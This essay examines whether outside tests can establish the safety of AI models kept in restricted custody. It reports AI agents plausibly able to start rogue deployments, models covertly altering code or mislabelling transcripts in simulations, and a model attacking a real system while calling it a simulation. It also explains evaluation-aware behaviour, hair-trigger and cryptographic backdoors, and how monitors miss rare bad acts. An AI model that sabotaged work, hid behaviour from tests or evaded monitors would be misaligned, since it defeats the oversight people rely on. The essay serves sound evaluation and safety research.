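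METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises the habit of concentrating safety tests just before release. An AI model can endanger the public earlier than that, since thieves may take the weights, employees may misuse the model, or an AI agent may sabotage research. A test just before release is too late to prevent these harms. That timing makes sense for cars, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure long before anyone uses the research. METR recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before they put a model into widespread internal use.

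There have since been examples at Anthropic. The Next Web reported on contractor traffic that ran for eleven months without biological-weapons filters. This traffic never went through the public service. In its August risk report, Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which it had no plans to release. Anthropic used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If some of that data goes into training later models, this is close to the case in the worked example. In a test of how well each model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Zvi.

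Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, so keeping Model 2 internal does not prove that the company thought it too dangerous to release. But in the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what models could do.

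The broadest outside evidence on internal use is METR's assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months.

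The companies took part on generous terms. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, and all of them could redact what they had shared. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, but it stands by the findings. If these terms distorted the report at all, they probably made it milder.

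Experiments give some idea of what harmful internal work might look like. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran models as agents in high-stakes simulations, and some models covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. A bad label in a company's training data could affect its next model. Researchers cannot tell from these simulations how often models do such things in ordinary work, and a model that recognises a simulation may act differently elsewhere.

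Anthropic expects to catch serious attempts before they cause a catastrophe. In Zvi's summary, Anthropic argues partly that a model would have to think about such an act many times before succeeding once, so monitors would catch it at least once. Zvi is sceptical because Anthropic overlooked unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

The argument also depends on how much of the traffic monitors read. Low volume makes bad acts rare, but it also gives monitors fewer of them to find. At one bad act every ten days, a monitor that read everything and missed nothing would find the first in about ten days. If all the bad acts fell in traffic where monitors read only one exchange in 5,000, the rate for Anthropic's least monitored kind, the average wait would be about 137 years.

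### How the setting can change a model's behaviour

Lockdown can change what a model does without changing its weights. The model's propensities are fixed for a given input, but that input includes anything it can read about its surroundings. For example, a system prompt may name a government agency, or a search tool may return an error because the network has no outside connection.

An investigation by Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that signs of a serious setting make a model more careful. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real system. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive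 actions. This was one model on one kind of task, so the result may not hold for other models or tasks.

The setting can also change as the model works in it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model may start with largely good aims and develop dangerous ones during use. One instance might act on a bad aim in a rare situation and leave traces in a shared codebase. Other instances would then read those traces and continue the pattern. Redwood gives a milder example of failure in the chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X.

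Suppose that in the earlier example one bad act leaves such a trace in a file that the model reads in half of the 10,000 daily tasks. If the model acts badly in one in 100 of those tasks, bad acts rise from one every ten days to about 50 a day. Nobody has changed the weights, and tests from before the file existed may have been accurate.

Confinement would stop such behaviour from spreading over the internet, but not through the company's own files. Redwood Research thinks such spread is still quite unlikely to make current models consistently hostile, because they are poor at long-term planning and at acting without being noticed, but it expects that to change. It also found that only one of the company reports it reviewed, Anthropic's on Mythos, explicitly discussed the problem, and that the report's overall risk assessment did not reflect that analysis.

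Over time, lockdown also affects how the model behaves, because fewer people find faults for the developer to correct. If the public service commits 100 bad acts a day and users notice and report 1% of them, the developer gets one report a day. At the same reporting rate, the internal version, with one bad act every ten days, would produce one report every 1,000 days. Employees may be much better than the public at spotting faults, but even if they reported half of the bad acts, the developer would wait an average of 20 days for the first report. The public service gives earlier warning, but it exposes people to 100 bad acts a day until the developer finds a remedy.

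A custodian can get some of the benefit of public use without offering its own copy to the public. If millions of people use Heron on the website, their complaints may reveal faults that the agency's copy shares. The agency's copy keeps those faults unless the developer passes on the corrections and somebody installs them on the classified network.

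## Is the model in custody the one that outsiders have tested?

Public complaints about Heron help the agency only if its copy behaves like the public one, and a restricted model often behaves differently. Developers now offer some models in both public and restricted versions. The restricted version usually refuses less because the developer vets the users instead of blocking their requests.

### Restricted versions and their public counterparts

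Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5, the public version, has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the building of frontier AI models. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. At launch, Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions.

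Anthropic gave Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters off to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. On its launch page, Anthropic calls that version Mythos 5 in one place and Fable 5 in another, so an outsider can't tell from the name alone which safeguards are running.

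The filters greatly change what a tester would measure. ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in attacking a web browser's code, awards up to 16 points per attempt. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Fable 5's hacking would mostly be testing Opus 4.8, which scores about half as well as Mythos 5, the restricted version.

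For other kinds of harmful behaviour, there is more evidence about the restricted version. Anthropic ran its main alignment audit, about 2,900 simulated investigations, on Mythos 5 without the filters. It ran only about 440 on Fable 5 with the filters on. All of these were attempts at misuse, and Opus 4.8 took over at some point in more than half of the resulting conversations. Outside testers received various iterations, some without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so a statement that outsiders tested the model can refer to more than one version.

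The same weights with the same filters may still behave differently if the system prompt changes. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its public website. A partner who runs the model through other software doesn't automatically get that correction. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the website's system prompt improved how the successor, Mythos 5.1, handled harmful requests.

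The public version can also change while keeping the same name. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* quoted the first edition of the system card, in which Anthropic said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness at building frontier models and that users would not see the limit. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the hidden limit with a switch to an Opus model. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on such work in the first two days may have measured a deliberately weakened model without knowing it.

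OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Everyone can use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders can use the same model with filters that block less. A smaller group, mainly people who protect critical infrastructure, can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive. In OpenAI's example, the standard version refused to write a demonstration attack for a published software flaw, while the version for vetted defenders wrote one. The defenders' version then refused to try the attack on a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to.

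Training changes the weights, so GPT-5.5-Cyber differs from GPT-5.5 more deeply than Mythos 5 does from Fable 5. In May, OpenAI said the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, but in June it released an update that it described as more permissive and more capable. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), the updated version scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. A tester who had examined the May version would have had to repeat the work about six weeks later.

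Outsiders know least about Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the launch on 5 June 2025. Anthropic describes the models as custom-built, better at intelligence documents and certain languages, and less likely to refuse work with classified material. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that they can run in top secret environments. The improvements suggest extra training, but Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how it made them. It says the models went through the same safety testing as other Claude models but gives no results.

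| Restricted version | Public version | What they share | What the developer relaxed | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | The weights | Filters on cybersecurity, or on biology and chemistry | Glasswing partners; selected biology researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | GPT-5.5 | Probably most of the training | Refusals trained into the model, for authorised security work | Vetted defenders, mostly of critical infrastructure |
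| Claude Gov | Ordinary Claude | Not public | Refusals to work with classified material | People working in classified environments |

Replacing safeguards with access limits is often sensible, since vetting provides information about users that the model lacks. But it makes the restricted version more dependent on its access controls. Someone who takes over a vetted user's account also gets a model that refuses less, so OpenAI requires users of its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant accounts.

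How much outsiders can infer about a restricted model from its public version depends on the behaviour and on how the two models differ. Findings about Fable 5's honesty in ordinary office work probably apply to Mythos 5 too, because the filters rarely trigger there. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about Mythos 5 from Fable 5's refusals to help with hacking. Even ordinary behaviour needs checking again in GPT-5.5-Cyber, because training a model to be more permissive about one subject may change how it handles others.

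### Passing every test before an update

Retraining can undermine outsiders' tests more than a change of filters can. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still behave very differently after the same small update.

The paper starts with a list of forbidden question-and-answer pairs, such as a request for help with a bomb and any answer that provides it. A model passes if it never gives a forbidden answer. The model then undergoes a single gradient update, which changes all its weights in the direction that would improve its answers on a batch of training examples. The model is robust to that batch if it still passes afterwards, however large the update. The paper proves that passing beforehand does not imply robustness, and that no amount of black-box testing before the update can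 distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. Under mild technical conditions, this holds for any list of forbidden answers and any batch, even one unrelated to those answers.

Two large networks can have different weights and still behave identically, because a network's behaviour does not fully determine its weights. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*. If both weights are 1, the output equals the input. The same is true if *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.1, so no black-box test can tell the two models apart.

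If both models are now trained for one step on an example with input 1 and correct output 2, each weight changes in proportion to the other, because the other weight determines how strongly a change affects the output. With a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the quantity to reduce, the first model's weights both become 1.1. It now multiplies its input by 1.21, which brings its output a little closer to 2. The second model's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, so it multiplies its input by about 11 and far overshoots the correct output.

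The proof rewrites part of the network as two layers, *W₁* and *W₂*, and inserts a matrix *A* and its inverse between them. Since *W₂A⁻¹AW₁* equals *W₂W₁*, the outputs stay the same for every input. But *A* affects how an update changes the weights, so someone can choose an *A* that makes the updated model give a particular forbidden answer. Each forbidden answer adds equations that *A* has to satisfy. Widening the layer adds unknowns, and with enough of them there is always a solution. The number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model grows in proportion to its spare parameters.

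This shows that such models can exist, but not how likely anyone is to have one. For their experiments, Bakman and colleagues made some deliberately from two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They trained each to answer acceptably as it stood, and to answer badly after one update on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They then put 500 harmful requests to the ordinary and fragile versions. The percentages of Llama's answers that an automated judge rated safe were:

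| Update before the test | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The Alpaca examples used to build the fragile model | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Dolly, another collection of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

Honesty and privacy failed in a similar way. After the original Alpaca update, the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6%. It also went from revealing none of a set of supposedly private facts to revealing all of them. In a separate experiment, the number of random sequences that Llama could hide until an update rose roughly in line with the number of trainable weights, as the theory predicts.

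Updates made of mathematics problems barely triggered the fault, so whoever plants one needs some idea of what the next update will contain. When the researchers made the update a tenth of the size, they could no longer produce a model that passed before the update and failed after it. The ordinary Llama stayed stable throughout the table. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that hair-trigger models arise in normal training.

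The fragile models in the experiments did not exactly match the originals either, as the small gap in the table's first row shows. A tester with both versions might have found a question they answered differently. But with only the fragile version, the tester would have seen a model that refused 95% of harmful requests, and would have had little reason for suspicion.

Suppose that outsiders test Heron thoroughly, and the agency then trains its copy on ten years of its own reports. The outsiders' results describe weights that the agency no longer uses. It seems unlikely that someone deliberately planted a flaw for this training to activate, since they would have had to do so during the original training and guess roughly what the agency would train on. The agency's training is more likely to weaken the model's refusals by accident. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work in which overtraining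 on as few as ten harmless examples undid a model's refusals.

The remedy is to test the model again after every update. The fragile Llama passed black-box tests before the update but failed the same tests immediately afterwards. The agency can retest the model itself, but the outside testers can do so only if the agency gives them access again. If the agency never retrains its copy, the theorem gives no reason to discard the earlier results, although they have other limits.

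### Can a user tell which model is answering?

Asking a model what it is isn't a reliable way to identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models about themselves in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The models often named the right family but were almost never right about their size or whether the operator had compressed them. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama, made by Meta, often changed its answer.

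Statistical tests are more reliable. The usual starting point is the work of Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, which treats the problem as one of deciding whether two piles of text came from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, since a model's answers vary. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the two sources is then:

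distance = average similarity within the trusted pile + average similarity within the service's pile − 2 × average similarity between the piles

If both sources are the same model, answers from different piles should be about as similar as answers from the same pile, so the distance should be close to zero. To find out whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the piles many times and recalculate the distance each time.

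In trials with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compression and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, which were unrelated to the training. This is encouraging for anyone who can query a model and wants to know whether its custodian has retrained it.

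In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one model. The companies all said they were running Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers detectably different from those the published weights produce, and each check cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove fraud. A company may compress a model to save money or make a mistake in its settings, and some versions differed from the original about as much as a different model would have.

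A dishonest provider can make detection harder. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely test questions and sends only those to the real model. A provider can also use a cheaper model for a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by measuring how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer. An honest change of settings makes the whole batch of answers more or less likely, so the test first adjusts for that and then counts the answers that still look unusual.

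When the provider diverted 10% of 200 requests to a substitute model, *API-TAIL* had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. In its comparisons on short answers, two older tests detected nothing. One was Gao and colleagues' method, and the other came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which had worked on compressed, fine-tuned and wholly replaced models. But *API-TAIL* also detected nothing in one of the remaining three settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, so the tests may be weakest when two versions are most alike.

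*API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, which outsiders do not have for Claude or GPT. Testers can instead collect reference answers from an endpoint they trust. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) does this to estimate what fraction of requests a provider diverts, and *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) compares a suspect service with fresh answers from the official one. These comparisons can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that quietly changes its own official model, because the reference changes too. If a tester used Mythos 5 as the reference for Fable 5, the test might also flag the switches to Opus 4.8, which are substitutions that Anthropic announces.

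Some outsiders may not even have tested the public model they named. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 research papers that used unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They examined three of the 17 resellers in depth, and 11 of the 24 endpoints they checked failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, a Gemini model scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Three resellers are too few to show how many of the 187 papers are wrong, but some findings about a named model's safety may describe a different model.

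An identity check also goes out of date when the model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Its method needs the probabilities the model assigns to words, which many services hide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids needing them by finding prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two words, because even a slight change in the weights then alters how often it chooses each. This makes continuous monitoring with ordinary queries about thirty times cheaper than with comparable methods. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators should treat such changes as a separate problem from substitution, because a provider may change how it runs a model and sincerely regard it as the same one.

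All these methods require querying the model, which outsiders can't do if the system is sealed. An official inside the agency could instead compare a few hundred reference answers from Heron's developer with answers from the agency's copy. Since the agency holds the weights, it could more easily compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and check it against the developer's. In both cases the public would have to trust the agency's report, unless hardware could prove what was running, an approach that Cai and colleagues consider promising. The agency may also have a custom version, as Claude Gov's users do. A matching fingerprint would then confirm only that the agency was running the model the developer had delivered, which outsiders may never have tested.

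## Can outside tests prove that a model is safe?

A model could pass every outside test and still be unsafe, even if the testers had exactly the model that the agency runs, with the same weights, filters and system prompt. How much the tests rule out depends on how the testers chose their questions and on whether the model behaves differently when there are signs of a test.

### What a clean record establishes

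A single harmful answer can prove that a model is unsafe. Clean tests can't prove the opposite, but they do put a ceiling on how often the model fails. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of all tasks, it gets through *n* independent tasks without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves

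(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tasks without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

If a model completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a tester needs 2,996 independent queries for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.1% of queries, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. A failure rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean runs, and checking them all at a minute each takes 50,000 hours.

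The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If a team writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, it has 3,000 prompts. But if the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, those prompts amount to only 30 trials, and the ceiling is about 10%, not 0.1%.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that its maker tests almost entirely on dry roads and then sells to somebody who lives in the snow. Let ε be the share of dangerous situations among the test inputs and δ their share in real use. Let *L* be the extra harm that the unsafe model does in such a situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. After *m* tests, any method of estimating the harm in real use has an average error of at least

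(δ*L* / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one. Suppose the dangerous situation makes up one test input in 100,000 but half of real inputs, and always does full harm. After 10,000 tests the average error can still be 11 percentage points, because the tester has probably never seen the situation. More tests of the same kind help only once there are enough of them to include it.

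A tester can also search for dangerous inputs instead of sampling at random. Srivastava proves that searching is no better than random sampling in the worst case, where the dangerous inputs follow no pattern. Real faults often have a pattern, so a good tester can probably do better than random sampling.

A confined system with a narrow, known job can meet both assumptions better than a public chatbot can. Suppose the agency uses Heron only to sort incoming diplomatic cables into twelve categories. It can pick 3,000 past cables at random, run Heron on them with the usual system prompt, and have officials check the results. Next month's cables will probably look much like last month's, unless a war breaks out. The questions people ask a public chatbot are not as stable, and some of its users are trying to make it misbehave.

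Confinement makes good evidence easier to produce, but only the agency can run this test, because the cables are secret. Outsiders would have to invent cables and hope that they resembled the real ones.

Access to the model's internals does not make up for a lack of real inputs. Srivastava analyses a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity and flags dangerous situations. If the probe is right 90% of the time, then by Srivastava's formula about 62,000 real inputs and as many test inputs are enough to guarantee an estimate of harm to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. But anyone who has real inputs can run the model on them and score the answers, and by the same kind of calculation about 740 would be enough. The archive of cables may therefore be more useful than the weights for measuring everyday harm.

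### Finite evidence fits many rules

The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate if the future resembles the tests. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that nobody can know whether it will. In his example, a model might have learned either to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Both rules produce the same answers before that date, so no earlier test could show which one the model had learned.

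That date has passed, but this eliminates only one rule, and anyone can write another with a later date. Arvan concludes that safety researchers are attempting the impossible, and that society will have to keep AI in check the way it does people, with police, armies and social pressure.

The argument proves too much, because it applies to anything people test. All the evidence about a bridge is also consistent with the bridge standing until next Tuesday and then collapsing. Engineers trust the bridge anyway because they know a lot about steel, including that nothing in it would cause a collapse on a set date. The worry is more serious for a language model, though only in degree, because people know much less about what training does to it.

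Arvan's example is also easier to test than it looks. A model with fixed weights has no clock, so it can act on the date only if the date appears in its input. A tester can write a later date into the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Power over humanity is harder to fake. As Arvan points out, no safety test has given a model real control of critical infrastructure, and a model's behaviour in a simulation may not match its behaviour with real control.

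### When behaviour depends on the test itself

Santos-Grueiro (2026) turns this worry about simulations into a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. It starts from a test regime, which is a finite procedure for questioning a model, such as a benchmark or a month of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Any such procedure can produce only a limited set of conversations.

A model shows evaluation awareness if its behaviour depends on a cue correlated with being tested. The cue may be a system prompt that announces an evaluation, or just unusually tidy formatting. The model doesn't need to have any concept of a test. The definition covers a model that hides a bad aim during testing, but also one that handles messy questions badly and is tested only on tidy ones, and the tester sees the same thing in both cases.

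Two hypotheses about a model are behaviourally equivalent under a test regime if they assign the same probability to everything the tester could observe. Santos-Grueiro calls the set of hypotheses equivalent to the true one its indistinguishability set. A test can narrow the possibilities to this set but no further.

The theorem assumes that the test is finite and that models can respond to cues. It also assumes two possible models, Safe and Twin, that behave identically in every conversation the test can produce, cues included, but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the tester cannot use any test in the regime to determine which model they have.

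The proof follows one conversation from start to finish. The tester's procedure determines the first question, so each possible question has the same probability for Safe and for Twin. Given the same question and cues, the two models give each possible answer with the same probability. The tester may base the next question on that answer, but does so in the same way for both models. Multiplying these probabilities shows that every complete transcript is equally likely under both models. The tester's verdict depends only on the transcripts, so a test that passes Safe 99% of the time also passes Twin 99% of the time, and repeating it a thousand times does not help tell them apart.

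The proof is short because its third assumption is that Twin exists. That assumption is hard to dispute for a finite test and a large network. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse in practice. Without it, Twin could differ from Safe only on questions that testers never asked, and testers could cover those questions by asking more of what real users ask. If Twin responds to cues that it is being tested, it can answer the same question safely in a test and unsafely in use.

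Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which agents cross a small grid containing lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in every test layout, but in later use half of the layouts have none. One agent always steers away from the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%, so the risky agent looked slightly better. In later use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48.4%.

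Santos-Grueiro also produced a version of the small open language model Llama-3.2-3B with such a switch. The model gave one harmless label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. On questions it had not seen, the model chose the intended label every time. When the system prompts made the same announcement in different words, it chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave neither label in two-thirds of those cases, and it gave the deployment label in only one of 1,440 attempts with reworded deployment prompts.

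The switch evidently depended on particular wording. A tester who reworded the prompts would have noticed the model's answers getting much worse, which is a reason to investigate further. But without the exact deployment wording, the tester would almost never have seen the second behaviour. Because the model only had to print labels, the experiment shows little about how well a larger model could switch between more complex behaviours.

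Ordinary training can teach a model the rule "behave well if this looks like a test" when the training examples reward it. Santos-Grueiro cites this result in answer to the common objection that training favours simpler rules, such as "behave well". The result does not show whether developers' normal training rewards the test-dependent rule by accident. It might, if every conversation that people grade shares some cue that real use lacks, because both rules would then earn the same marks. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behaviour implies deception, and still considers behavioural tests indispensable.

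### How much can a cue give away?

Testers can reduce the problem by removing cues. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use:

largest difference in the probability of any act ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *I* is the amount of information that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test. If *I* is zero, the model cannot behave differently on average in a test than outside one, whatever its aims.

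Even a small *I* allows a large difference in behavior between tests and real use. In a simple case where half of the inputs are tests and the best possible guesser can use the cues to tell the two apart 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02. The probability of a harmful act could then differ by up to 20 percentage points. To reduce this to one point, the tester has to remove cues until the guesser is right only 50.5% of the time. A one-point difference could still mean 1,000 extra harmful acts in 100,000 tasks.

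*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites experiments by Needham and colleagues in which language models told tests from real use with accuracy well above chance, even without explicit markers. Santos-Grueiro then tried to train models so that cues distinguishing tests from real use were harder to find in their internal activity. The training reduced test-dependent failures with no measurable loss of usefulness, but results varied between models, and stronger training sometimes brought back failures that weaker training had suppressed. In some cases, the failures faded even though the cue was still readable inside the model. The method makes test-dependent behaviour harder to sustain but does not guarantee that it is gone.

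A custodian can test the model more directly. The agency could occasionally slip an invented cable into Heron's normal work, written by the same officials in the same format and not marked as a test. An outsider who tests the public version can't do this, because its system prompt and documents are different and may themselves be cues. Even the custodian can't safely stage some situations with real tools, and a fake tool may look fake. Cues can also make a model mistake a real setting for a fake one, as when Claude Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation.

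### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

In principle, a tester who kept searching might still find the input that makes Twin misbehave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can make this search hopeless. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The model works well, but the firm has kept a secret key. With the key, the firm can change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the model approves the loan. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger.

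The construction relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update came from them. The signer uses a secret key to sign any message, and publishes a second key that lets anyone easily check the signature. Forging a signature without the secret key is hard. The dishonest firm builds the check into the model, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is invalid, as it almost always is, the model answers normally. If it is valid, the model gives the answer the firm wants.

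Anyone who finds an input on which this model and the honest version disagree has in effect forged a signature. So if forgery is infeasible, finding such an input is too, even for a tester who can query both versions side by side. If one in 2¹²⁸ possible signatures is valid, a tester who guessed a billion times a second for the age of the universe would have roughly one chance in a trillion of finding a valid one.

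The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, though nobody has proved it. The backdoor can also survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that ordinary training steps don't change it, unlike the models that a single update transforms.

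White-box access helps somewhat against the signature backdoor, because an inspector who can see the weights might notice the checking mechanism, but they couldn't find an input that sets it off. For two simple types of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The firm only has to tamper with the random numbers that training starts from. This second proof doesn't cover large language models.

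Srivastava adapts the idea to a case where the adversary is the custodian, who runs the system and holds the key. Every input in real use can then be a trigger, while a tester has practically no chance of producing one. Outsiders who tested the same weights would learn nothing about what the custodian could make the model do. The proof assumes that testers cannot compute the function inside the model's trigger check, since they could otherwise make triggers too.

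The main reply to these results is that somebody has to plant such a backdoor, since no one expects a model to learn a signature scheme by accident in ordinary training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the attacker also needs the right kind of access, because adding labelled examples to the training data is not enough to give a backdoor cryptographic protection. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the trigger rule from the attacker's examples. A defender with white-box access and equally many labelled examples can run the same training, and so can learn any rule that the model can.

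Kaneko tested this on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters each. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the backdoored models followed it on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was a kind that cryptographers use, both the models and the defenders scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The models had memorised many of their training examples but had learned nothing that worked on new ones.

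This result is of limited help to an outside tester, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a tester who has seen only good behaviour has none. The result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have a few triggers to work from.

Access control also helps in judging who could have planted an undetectable backdoor. The known cryptographic backdoors all require more than poisoned labels, such as direct access to the weights or to the randomness in training. If a custodian can show that very few people could change the weights, and that each change left a record, such a backdoor becomes less likely. Good access control can therefore provide evidence about a danger that black-box tests cannot detect, provided that the people with access are not under suspicion.

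Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't require finding the backdoor. A customer could demand proof that the developer ran an agreed training procedure with genuinely random numbers, but such proof is expensive and doesn't help if the customer relies on the developer to design the procedure. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a small trigger, though a developer who knows how much noise to expect can build a trigger that survives it.

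### No general method, but particular proofs

Reading the complete program is not a general solution either. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use this "halting problem" in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, final version 2021) to show that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people.

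No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will do harm. If one existed, we could take any program and write a new one that runs the old one in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm only if the old one stopped, so checking the new program would reveal whether the old one stops. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none has.

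Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. But they define containment strictly: a guard must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A guard that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless doesn't contradict the theorem, but it would also block a lot of useful work, a familiar drawback of isolation.

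The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. For example, we can prove that a program that prints "yes" and stops is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers verify restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but think a superintelligence would need far too wide a range of inputs for this to work.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They argue that developers should build AI from components with proven properties, so that safety follows from the design. They also point out that an ordinary neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation and accepts only inputs up to a certain length. Somebody could therefore, in principle, test every input. But an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible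 values, so testing them all is impossible in practice for a chatbot.

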